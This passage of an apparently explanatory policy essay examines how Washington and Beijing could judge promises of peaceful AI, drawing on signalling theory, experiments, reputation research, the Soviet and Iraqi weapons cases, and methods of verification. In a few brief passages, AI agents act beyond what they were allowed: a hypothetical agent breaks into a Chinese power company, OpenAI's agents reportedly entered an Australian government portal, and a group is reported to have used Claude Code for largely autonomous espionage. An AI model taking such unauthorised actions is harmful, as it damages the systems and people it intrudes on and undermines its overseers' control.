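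Doubt about success makes penalties more useful. Suppose an attempt to dominate B would work 60% of the time, and A would lose 50 to retaliation if it failed. The attempt would be worth 40 to a hostile A (60% of 100, minus 40% of 50), so a penalty of 40 would be enough to prevent it. If the chance of success were only 30%, the attempt would be worth −5, and a hostile A would hold back without any penalty.

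The same doubt helps sunk costs much less. If A had only a 10% chance of becoming dominant, a hostile A would still pay up to 30 to avoid a war now, while a peaceful A would pay up to 20. Sunk costs could distinguish the two only if war were worse for peaceful states than for hostile ones, which is plausible but which the game doesn't allow. If a peaceful A would lose 40 in a war, it would pay up to 40 to avoid one, and a payment of 35 would prove that it was peaceful.

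The game also assumes that both sides know how likely dominance is. In practice, B may think A is close to dominance when A's own engineers know it isn't. A could say so, but B would have little reason to believe it either, since a hostile state about to pull ahead would also play down its lead. Patell and Guest argue that B might attack because of what it believes about American AI, even if the belief is wrong.

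If B is unsure about A's lead as well as A's intentions, A needs to do less to reassure B. A only has to keep B's fear below the level at which B would choose war. Researchers disagree about how likely any government is to start a war over a rival's AI, and some think it very unlikely. B may also expect to catch up in a few years, and then A's promise only has to hold until that happens.

The American lead in 2026 looks more like this uncertain case than the one in the game. American officials talk about winning, but neither government can know that the leader in AI could disarm or dominate the other. A serious penalty for breaking a promise about AI could therefore reassure China even if it were much smaller than the game requires. Spending money to show goodwill would still be weak evidence of peaceful intentions.

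### What people do with words and costs

The game assumes that players reason correctly about each other, but experiments suggest that people listen to statements they should in theory ignore, and sometimes overlook sacrifices that should impress them.

In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had undergraduates play for money in a game about threats. Each defender faced eight challengers in turn. Challengers decided whether to challenge, and if they did, the defender decided whether to fight or give in. One defender in three was strong and earned more by fighting, while the others were weak and earned more by giving in. Challengers did not know which type they faced, but they could see how the defender had responded to earlier challenges.

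After five games without communication, defenders could send each challenger a private message saying whether they would fight. Later challengers never saw the message, so a defender could bluff without damaging their reputation. In theory, every defender should have threatened to fight, and every challenger should have ignored the threat.

In the first round of each game, 83% of challengers went ahead when there were no messages, but only 38% did so after receiving a threat. In the second round, if nobody had yet challenged the defender, the figures were 100% and 52%. In later rounds threats no longer deterred challengers, who were slightly more likely to go ahead if they had received one. Tingley and Walter think this was because challengers could by then see how the defender had behaved.

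Threats helped even defenders who had already given in once. After a threat, 85% of challengers went ahead against them, compared with 95% without messages.

The threats were also partly truthful, as weak defenders fought more often in the first round after threatening to, although they gained nothing by keeping their word. Tingley and Walter suggest that some players misunderstood the game, so a threat showed the challenger that the defender understood it. Others may have disliked lying or wanted to be consistent. Anger might also explain some of the fighting. In a later experiment, reported in *Credible Threats* (2025), threats changed what people expected to earn and made those who sent them more willing to punish others at their own expense.

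Everyone in Tingley and Walter's study had played the silent version first, so practice may account for part of the drop from 83% to 38%. Undergraduates playing for small sums are also a weak guide to presidents, who have advisers and intelligence agencies. But a president meeting a new rival may have almost as little information as a challenger in the first round.

People can also be unmoved by costly signals. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) ran three experiments in which he randomly gave some players stronger reasons to stand firm. As theory predicts, those players were more likely to pay a sunk cost to show their resolve. But contrary to the senders' expectations, receivers were about as likely to back down without the payment as with it. A free threat deterred 51% of receivers online and 56% in a laboratory at MIT.

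A government that gives up a lot to make a gesture about AI could make the same mistake as Quek's senders. Its officials know what they gave up, and may read a cool response as proof that the other side is hostile or not listening, when the other side may not have noticed the sacrifice or may think it small.

The payments in those experiments were low, at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. Quek's later study tested larger ones. In it, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over territory, with one of the four kinds of cost set at 0, 2 or 10. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

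| Kind of cost | Rating with no cost | Rating with a cost of 2 | Rating with a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, a low cost did no better than none. High costs clearly raised the rating for sunk costs and tied hands, but for installment costs the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 could have been chance. Only reducible costs raised the rating at both levels. Quek tentatively suggests that people find it easy to believe a country will do whatever gets its money back.

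These results call for caution because the four groups gave different ratings even when the threat cost nothing. Their averages, shown in the first column, ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Quek assigned people to the groups at random, so the wording of the descriptions probably caused most of that gap. The gap is larger than the effect of a high cost for every kind of cost except reducible costs.

These were also threats rather than promises of peace, and the difference matters most for sunk costs. If an expensive promise impresses people as much as an expensive threat did, a hostile state could win their trust by spending heavily, because in the game it can afford to spend more than a peaceful state.

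Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, found a small-scale version of this problem in an experiment where some promises took more effort to send than others. Receivers trusted the senders of higher-effort promises more often, but those senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When he asked the receivers directly, they said they did not believe higher-effort promises were more reliable, although they had just acted as if they were.

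### When cheap talk is worth hearing

A statement that anyone could make can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie. Tingley and Walter cite earlier experiments in which players who wanted to coordinate did better once they could talk, even though nothing forced them to tell the truth. Governments sometimes have no reason to lie about AI either. If A is about to test an automated air defence system near B's border, it will usually want B to know the date so that B doesn't mistake the test for the start of a war. B can generally believe the date, even if it believes nothing else A says about its armed forces.

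Rivals can share an interest like this during a crisis. In October 1962 Kennedy privately promised Khrushchev that the United States would remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey, which it did. Tingley and Walter note that many people credit this promise with persuading Khrushchev to take Soviet missiles out of Cuba. But Kennedy and Khrushchev also badly wanted to avoid a nuclear war, so it is hard to say how much the promise did by itself.

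A judge can also learn something from cheap talk if some of the people who could lie are unwilling to. In an experiment described in *Cheap Talk is Not Cheap*, about half of the players who meant to act uncooperatively did not copy the messages that cooperative players sent. If all the cooperative players had sent the message, hearing it would have raised the probability that a player was cooperative from 50% to 67%, well above the 51% in the example of state A's announcement.

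This reluctance to lie probably does less to make a government's declaration reliable. The official who reads it out may not know about a secret programme and may sincerely repeat a false assurance. Officials who do know can leave the announcement to a spokesman, even if they would hate to lie in person.

Some messages sent through the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 could be much better evidence of intentions than others. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and Washington tells Beijing that it was an accident. A government that had ordered the break-in would say the same, so the message alone is weak evidence. If Washington also sends the commands that shut the agent down, Chinese engineers can test them within minutes. A government behind a deliberate attack would be less likely to send those commands,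 at least until the agent had finished its job.

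## Weigh the record of past conduct

Beijing would judge a message from Washington about a runaway AI agent partly by what Washington had told it about earlier accidents. Governments that doubt a rival's word often look first at its past conduct, but a state can have three reputations, which may not match.

A state has a reputation for honesty if others expect it to tell the truth and keep its promises. It has a reputation for restraint if they expect it not to coerce others even when it would gain by doing so, and a reputation for resolve if they expect it to risk war to get its way.

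Whether a state keeps a promise of peaceful AI depends on its honesty and restraint. Resolve matters more for threats, and it can make a promise of peace less reassuring, since few governments would want a cyberweapon in the hands of a neighbour that never backs down. Most research on reputation has been about resolve, so anyone using it to judge promises has to be careful.

### Whether past conduct matters at all

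Leaders have often fought partly to protect their country's reputation. Harry Truman said that failing to respond in Korea in 1950 "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere", a remark quoted in Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). The political scientists Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press doubted that rivals give reputation so much attention.

Mercer argued that leaders explain a rival's conduct by its character if they dislike the conduct, and by its circumstances if they welcome it. When an adversary backs down, they attribute this to the situation and don't expect it to happen again. An adversary can therefore gain a reputation for resolve, but not for weakness. The same habit could lead a government to dismiss a promise its rival kept and remember one the rival broke, so anyone judging the rival's intentions has to correct for this bias.

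Press found that German leaders in the crises of the 1930s believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured Britain and France, and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany. Whether the two countries had kept earlier commitments made no difference. He reached similar conclusions about the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*, he observes that leaders take care to keep their own commitments because they assume rivals keep track, but ignore whether those rivals keep theirs.

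In a remark published by Dartmouth, where he teaches, Press argues that people believe a threat if the state has the power to carry it out and an interest in doing so, even if it has bluffed before. If promises work the same way, China should spend less time on America's past promises and more on what the United States would gain by breaking this one.

Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2003) explains why even rival states might benefit from honesty. In her model diplomacy is cheap talk, but states meet repeatedly over issues that matter to them to different degrees. Suppose state A cares little about its current dispute with state B. A might get its way by bluffing that it will fight. But if B discovers the bluff, it will stop believing A for a while, and A may need B to believe a real threat during that time. A may therefore do better to give way in the current dispute.

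Her theory is about honesty, so it is closer than the work on resolve to the problem of judging peaceful intentions for AI, although the statements it covers are still mostly about willingness to fight. It also holds only if A will later need B to believe what it says, which may not be true if A expects to become dominant.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used records of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars, to test whether past conduct matters. They counted a country as having backed down if it yielded without using force, and assumed the effect on its reputation faded over ten years. They looked at how often other countries started new disputes with it, allowing for differences in military strength, alliances, distance, democracy and recent involvement in disputes.

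| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Backed down last year, compared with not in the past ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out challenges from the country it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Backed down over territory last year, counting only new challenges over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory in the past ten years, compared with one last year | 50% higher |

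Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think Press missed this effect because he looked at decisions made during crises. By then, officials have already used a rival's record to judge how much the rival cares about the issue, and may no longer mention that record. Argentina's foreign minister expected Britain not to fight for the Falkland Islands in 1982 because Britain had given way over Suez and Rhodesia. Argentine officials discussed that history before they invaded, so a historian who read only documents from the crisis would not find the discussion.

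Disputes between any two countries are rare in a given year, so a doubled risk may still be small. Countries that back down may have weaknesses that their rivals can see but the data do not include, and these could explain some of the higher risk. The result held when the researchers compared each pair of countries with itself over time, which accounts for lasting differences between pairs but not for a new weakness.

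A sceptic writing in the defence magazine War on the Rocks accepted that a state's record probably influences potential adversaries, but rejected the argument that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. Reviewers in a roundtable held by RJISSF, a forum on international security, said the dispute between supporters and sceptics was unresolved.

There is also some evidence about promises. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo wrote in War on the Rocks that countries that keep their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms. But a promise of peaceful AI is a promise to hold back rather than to help an ally, perhaps at a time when the state could gain a great deal by breaking it.

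The result about territory suggests that judges should look for past promises that resemble the present one. A state's record on dual-use technology is probably a better guide to its AI promises than its record on fishing rights. The study also shows why restraint can be hard to offer, since a government that slows its AI programme to reassure a rival may worry that the rival will see it as weak and demand more.

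### Whether the record belongs to the leader or the state

In a 2014 study, *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth asked 1,804 Americans recruited online to read about a territorial dispute between two unnamed countries, A and B. They randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in its last two disputes, and whether its current leader had been in charge at the time. They also told some people that the leader had complete control over foreign policy, and others that he had very little.

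People who read that country A had stood firm before put the chance that it would do so again at 80% on average, compared with 35% for those who read that it had backed down. This 45-point gap was still 35 points when A had a new leader, so most of the reputation belonged to the country. Past conduct had a larger effect when the leader was the same, by 24 points if he had complete control and by 16 if he had very little.

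A second experiment used a detailed scenario of a confrontation between the United States and Iran. Past conduct again had a large effect, but keeping the same leader added only 11 points if he was powerful and 5 if he was not. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's historical data also suggest that replacing a leader does not erase the effect of a country's past conduct, because countries that had backed down faced about the same added risk whether or not the leader responsible was still in office.

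Renshon and colleagues argue that it makes sense for observers to attribute past conduct to whoever has the most influence over the decision. By that reasoning, an American should give extra weight to what China has done since Xi took power in 2012, because he dominates its foreign policy. A Chinese official might give more weight to Trump's record when judging a promise about the next two years, and to the longer American record when judging one meant to last. However, all of these results are about resolve, and the participants in the experiments were members of the public.

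### The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. Members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but may keep amounts they can justify for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. The treaty did not provide for inspectors.

While it was joining the treaty, the Soviet government expanded its weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, which officially developed vaccines and other medical products. Some of its institutes did real civilian research, but they also worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

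In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax, a disease caused by bacteria that can survive for years as spores. At least 66 died. Soviet officials said the victims had caught it from the meat of infected animals. The explanation was plausible, because anthrax did occur in the region's livestock and people can catch it that way.

The United States publicly questioned the meat explanation in 1980. Soviet doctors presented their evidence to American scientists in 1988 and persuaded some of them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, also thought the explanation plausible.

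Soviet secret police had seized the hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes from their autopsies. The samples showed chest damage typical of inhaling the spores. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said that military work had caused the outbreak.

Meselson went to the city with a team that year and again in 1993. They interviewed victims' families and worked out where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from a military laboratory, and livestock had died in villages further along the same line. This pattern matched the wind direction recorded that day and showed that the laboratory had released the spores.

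The Soviet Union lied about what its institutes were for and about how its citizens had died. Its record on restraint was better, as it is not known to have used these weapons in a war. For someone judging an AI programme, the case shows that real civilian research can go on beside military work, and that a detailed and plausible account of an accident can be false. The deception continued under four successive Soviet leaders, which supports the view that a record can belong to a state rather than to one leader.

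But the Soviet Union did carry out some arms agreements. It destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under a 1987 treaty with the United States, which allowed American inspectors to watch. American accusations were also not always right. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in Southeast Asia, where witnesses described a "yellow rain". Meselson and other scientists later found that samples of the yellow material were largely bee droppings.

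The Soviet side also disbelieved a promise that the United States had kept. President Richard Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, later said he had assumed it continued in secret. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991.

### Iraq's largely true denial

Under Saddam Hussein, Iraq attacked Iran in 1980, used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and Iraqi Kurds, and invaded Kuwait in 1990. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, as well as its longer-range missiles.

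Iraq declared some of its weapons and hid others. For four years it denied having made any biological weapons, and told inspectors that its Al Hakam factory produced animal feed. The factory had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, a powerful poison. In July 1995, after inspectors found evidence that Iraq had imported huge amounts of material for growing bacteria, it admitted making germs for weapons. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

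By then Iraq had already destroyed most of its forbidden weapons. It did this secretly in the summer of 1991, without full records, perhaps to hide how much it had owned. Kamel told inspectors that the weapons were gone, but Iraq couldn't prove it. If its accounts were short by 100 shells, inspectors couldn't tell whether Iraq had destroyed them or hidden them. A state that deleted a dangerous AI model in private would have even more trouble proving that it had kept no copy, because one could fit on a few hard drives.

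In December 2002 Iraq gave the UN a declaration of about 12,000 pages saying that it had no weapons of mass destruction. Iraq would have said the same if it had been hiding them, so the declaration could not restore the credibility it had lost by lying earlier. Those lies were recent, concerned the same weapons and came from the same leader.

After the invasion of 2003, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active biological or nuclear weapons programme in the regime's last years. Troops found old chemical shells from before 1991, many of them corroded. The group also concluded that Saddam had wanted to restart some programmes once sanctions ended. His denial that he had such weapons was therefore largely true, but it would have been a poor guide to what he would do later.

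Saddam told an American interrogator that he had feared showing weakness to Iran more than he had feared the American response. According to the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied captured Iraqi records, Iraqi officials also worried that revealing more would expose earlier lies and bring more punishment instead of relief.

Anyone judging Iraq's denials in 2002 had good reason to distrust them, but past lies do not show that a new denial is false. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites without finding stockpiles of banned weapons. That should have made it seem less likely that the weapons existed, although Iraq had hidden things from inspectors before.

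The case for invading Iraq also damaged the American record. Much of the evidence that Secretary of State Colin Powell presented to the Security Council in February 2003 was wrong, and whether he believed it matters little to other governments. A Chinese official who hears an American accusation based on secret intelligence now has good reason to ask for proof.

### What Washington and Beijing hold against each other

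The evidence behind the two governments' complaints about AI varies widely in quality. Some complaints are based on published policies, and others on allegations by a company or an official.

| Who complains | Subject | What is established | What is alleged or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Espionage using AI | Anthropic reported misuse of its model | The Chinese state's role |
| United States | Military-civil fusion | It is official Chinese policy | How far leading AI companies take part |
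| United States | Copying of models | American companies forbid it | Whether DeepSeek did it, and whether Beijing approved |
| China | Export controls | The United States published the rules | Whether they serve security or hold China back |
| China | Talk of dominance | American officials use the word | Whether they mean commercial leadership or coercion |
| China | Leaving agreements | The United States has left several | Whether it would leave one on AI |

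In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a particularly hostile version of the American case. They claim that China wants limits on AI because it intends to break them, while American law would force the United States to comply. Their main examples of cheating on arms control are the Soviet Union and interwar Germany, which are weak evidence about China. They accuse China itself of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations.

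According to the essay, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section on the current state of AI. That section contains many of the essay's factual claims, including one about Anthropic, so a judge should look for the original evidence behind them.

Anthropic claimed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to carry out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign autonomously. It said the group attacked about 30 targets and got into roughly four. Anthropic could see how the group used its model, so it is a good witness to what happened. It is harder for outsiders to check its conclusion that the Chinese state was behind the group.

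Spying would also not break any promise about AI that China has made to the United States. Two statements from a press conference that Xi held with President Barack Obama in September 2015 are a closer test. In one, the two presidents announced that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. American officials later accused China of breaking that pledge, which China denied.

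Xi also said that China did not intend to militarise the islands it was building in the South China Sea. China later placed missiles on several of them and called its deployments defensive. Like AI, the islands' runways and harbours had both civilian and military uses, so Xi's statement closely resembled a promise of peaceful AI, and an American has good reason to count what followed against China.

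Military-civil fusion is China's policy of getting companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay by a critic of American export controls, calls the policy largely misunderstood and claims that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian firms with little or no connection to the military. Even if that is right, the People's Liberation Army can download a company's open model and use it without the company's help. The United States also draws on private firms for military AI. In 2025 its Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

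Copying is the weakest of these complaints as evidence of whether China keeps its word. A developer can ask a competitor's model many questions, then train its own model to give similar answers. Dodge and Hochberg say that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, almost certainly trained on the output of Western models even though this was prohibited. If so, DeepSeek broke other companies' rules, but anyone judging China's intentions would need to know whether the Chinese government ordered or protected the copying before counting it against the state.

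China's complaints are mostly about published American rules. The Cairo Review describes a series of export controls since October 2022 that came to cover more types of chips, more manufacturing tools and many more Chinese companies. In April 2025 the US government blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits, then reversed the decision within months. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that complying with current American rules gives them little protection from new ones.

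The rule of 16 November 2026 restricts remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Remote access lets a company use this hardware over the internet without importing it. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times. He Weiwen, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing research organisation, told the newspaper that Washington needed to take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits could test the improved relations between China and the US.

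American officials had reasons to close this route. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of public tender documents that found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Singapore had also charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about where servers containing such chips were going. The tender documents were direct evidence of demand, though the fraud charges had not been proven.

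Issuing the rule just before the Shenzhen meeting may have looked insulting in Beijing. But Global Times does not identify a promise that the rule broke, and Washington had been openly restricting China's access to chips for four years. The rule is therefore better evidence about American restraint than about American honesty. It shows that the United States will use its control over chips to hold back a rival, even while its president seeks better relations.

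American officials have also given China reasons to doubt that they want only safety. Trump's AI plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". That might mean selling the world's best chips and models, but a Chinese official who fears a decisive American advantage has little reason to assume so. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to keep "escalation dominance" in AI weapons, meaning the ability to prevail however far a conflict escalates. They are private scholars, so their essay is much weaker evidence of the government's intentions.

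The United States has left several agreements that earlier presidents made. Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, when international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. He has also taken the country out of the Paris climate agreement twice. The United States did not have to lie to do this, since the Paris agreement allows members to leave and the deal with Iran was never a treaty. But these withdrawals are good evidence that an American promise may not survive an election, and they would count against a new president's promises too.

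Each side's list leaves out the promises the other has kept. For example, there is no public sign that either government has broken the 2024 nuclear pledge, although outsiders might not notice if one had.

### The companies' own records

OpenAI was late to tell Australia that its agents had broken into a government portal in 2026. If an American company were equally slow after its agent entered a Chinese network, Chinese engineers might find the intruder before Washington knew about it. Beijing could then take the silence for an attempt to hide an attack.

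A late notice from OpenAI shows that Washington could not safely rely on voluntary reports to promise China immediate warning. The delay does not show that OpenAI meant to conceal anything, because a company may need time to discover what its agents have done.

Anthropic's record raises a different doubt. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company committed to pausing the training of more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that pledge in a new version, effective February 2026, under which it would not pause if it lacked a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic published the change rather than breaching the pledge in secret, and it had never made the pledge to China.

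But the old pledge would have mattered most when competitors were close behind, which is when the new policy allows the company to continue. A government that promises to slow its AI programme could face the same pressure from a rival state. If the pledge lets it speed up again whenever its lead is in danger, the rival should expect that it will.

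## Look for evidence that does not depend on the speaker's word

If David Sacks is right that the United States "can't verify" what China does with AI, American officials have little to go on except China's statements and its record. Verification means checking, by agreed means or by intelligence, that a state does what it says. Some promises are easier to verify than others, because outsiders can count some parts of an AI programme from a distance but couldn't recognise others even up close.

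### Why some technologies are easier to check

Nearly all weapons use technology that also has civilian uses, yet governments have limited many of them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains where governments succeeded and where they failed in terms of two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether states develop and deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. Battleships are easy to distinguish because they have armour and large guns that no cargo ship carries. When distinguishability is low, a rival has to look much more closely to spot cheating.

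Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology, and it determines how much an inspection reveals. An inspector in a nuclear fuel plant learns little beyond nuclear fuel, but one who visits a shipyard to measure battleships may also see the submarine in the next dock.

These two properties give four combinations.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles after 1970: the superpowers agreed limits and relied on their own intelligence to check them | Warships: the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 set limits without any inspections |
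| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear material: most states accepted intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons after 1970: three rounds of talks failed |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone", because a rival would need to look closely and neither side can safely allow that.

The missile case is persuasive because the technology changed between two attempts at an agreement. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union was launching spacecraft with the same rockets and from the same facilities as its missiles, so the United States asked to inspect both missile and space launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos and launched spacecraft on larger rockets from well-known sites. American analysts could now tell the two apart, so the United States stopped demanding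 inspections and the two governments agreed on limits.

Peaceful and military uses of space technology became harder to tell apart. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and American analysts could usually identify them. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that they would not use the shuttle as a weapon, but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could reveal too much about other American space systems.

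To test the theory more widely, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Because some changed over time, they counted 29 episodes. Five fell in the dead zone, and of those, only biological weapons produced an agreement, the 1972 convention. It had no inspectors, which helped the Soviet Union hide the programme that caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. By their own assessment, 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

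This record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, knowing how each episode had ended. They also count motor vehicles among the five dead-zone cases, though they list no attempt at an agreement on them. Politics could also explain some of the failures, and other scholars blame the collapse of the anti-satellite talks on worsening US-Soviet relations in 1979. But those talks had already stalled over the space shuttle and similar questions when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the two governments had signed a treaty on missiles in June.

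### Where AI belongs

AI is not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe discuss it only in their conclusion, where they predict that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to look like civilian AI except deep in its software, and they expect states to refuse to let others inspect that software because it could reveal so much about their other forces and products.

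This is plausible for AI as a whole, but a rival would check its parts in different ways.

| Part | Can an outsider tell its military use from its civilian use? | What would a close inspection give away? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | No, the same file can serve both | Almost everything, since anyone who copies the weights has the model |
| Data centres | They can see the building but not what it is for | Little if inspectors only count machines, a great deal if they examine the work |
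| Chips | They can recognise and count AI chips but not tell what they are for | Little about numbers and locations, a great deal about use |
| Deployed weapons | Often for the weapon itself, rarely for how much it decides alone | How the weapon finds its targets, and so how to fool it |

Model weights give outsiders little evidence of a state's intentions, because an official could copy them from a hospital's server to a hacking unit's in an afternoon and no outsider would detect the transfer.

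Chips are more like nuclear material, because they are physical objects that governments can number and count. The comparison is imperfect, since AI chips have thousands of uses and uranium enrichment has few. Vaynman and Volpe's results don't test it, because they left microprocessors out of their data on the grounds that a component is not a weapon. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that a state gives away much less by declaring which chips it owns than by declaring how it uses them. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear bases were.

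A data centre is easy to find, but it is hard to tell what it is being used for. An American official described the same problem with nuclear plants in a 1967 memo that Vaynman and Volpe quote. He wrote that governments could often locate a foreign plant by themselves, but what went on inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection".

The wording of a promise can make it easier to check. If state A promises not to use a data centre for military work, state B has to tell military work from civilian work. If A promises not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computation, B only has to measure the computation. The second kind of promise takes some of AI out of the dead zone, but it restricts A's hospitals and universities as well as its army.

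Deployed weapons are probably the hardest thing to check after model weights. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) thought that five years of serious work could make rules on data centre computing verifiable, but that rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be verifiable only to a limited degree. A drone that waits for an officer's approval may differ from one that does not by a single setting. Baker and colleagues add that narrow military systems may need little computing power, so a limit on large training runs could miss them. The promise about military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen is therefore among the hardest AI promises for either side to check.

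The country matters as well as the technology. Kot's (2025) Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that foreigners find a civilian laboratory harder to interpret if its government directs private companies or closely links civilian and military industry. It traces how the United States moved from refusing to sell to particular military users in China towards restricting advanced technology for the whole country, as American officials lost confidence that they could separate military users from civilian ones. The thesis is a single case study, and Kot warns against contrasting American markets too sharply with Chinese state control. Beijing has a similar problem interpreting the work of American AI companies that have Pentagon contracts.

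### What an inspection gives away

Even a state that is keeping its promise may refuse to let a rival check, because any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating might also reveal enough to help the rival attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is a main reason why arms control is rare.

Suppose A invites B's engineers to confirm that A's model for finding weaknesses in electricity grid software is only for defence. To check properly, they would have to run the model on real software and read what it found, which would include weaknesses in A's own grid. An honest A might well refuse them that access, so B should not treat a refusal as strong evidence that A is hostile.

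States have reason to fear that inspectors will spy on them. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspections to steal industrial secrets. But they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

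Governments have sometimes made inspections less revealing by limiting when and where they take place. The 1987 missile treaty, for example, set an end date for its inspections. Such limits would work less well for AI, because a state can secretly keep a copy of a model it says it has deleted.

### Why "we have no such system" is harder to prove

B can check A's claim that a particular model failed a test of writing cyberattacks if B has access to that model and a good test. But to check a claim that A has no model that can write cyberattacks, B has to know about every model A has.

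Baker and colleagues break the larger problem into four tasks. B has to check that A has described its declared computing truthfully, that this computing follows the rules, that A is not also using its declared data centres for undeclared work, and that A has no hidden data centres. For the claim about one model, B can mostly skip the last two tasks.

A state that wants to cheat only has to get past one of these checks, so it will choose the weakest. Suppose State B would catch a false description or a broken rule 90% of the time and secret work in a known data centre 80% of the time, but would find a hidden data centre only 40% of the time. State A will hide a data centre, so State B's chance of catching it is 40%.

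With these invented figures, B may also learn little from finding nothing. If B put the chance that A had a hidden data centre at 50% before searching, finding nothing should lower that estimate only to about 38%. If the search would have found a hidden site 90% of the time, the estimate should fall to 9%.

Baker and colleagues consider only computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Most of the methods they describe would not reliably catch a small team adapting an existing model, so A could not use them to prove that it has no small, specialised cyberweapon.

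### What a judge could check

Methods of checking differ in how much help B needs from A. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) divides them into three groups: those that need little or no access to A's territory, those that need A's permission, and those that depend on rules for advanced hardware.

B can use satellite images to look for data centres without asking anyone's permission. The images show new buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, which B can use to estimate how much power a site draws and how many chips it could run. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. A site drawing 150 megawatts could therefore run about 100,000 of them. If A has declared only 40,000, B has good reason to ask about the difference.

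A may have an innocent explanation, such as other equipment on the site. A could also spread its chips across many ordinary-looking buildings. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. B can learn from images and power estimates how much computing A could do, but almost nothing about why A wants it.

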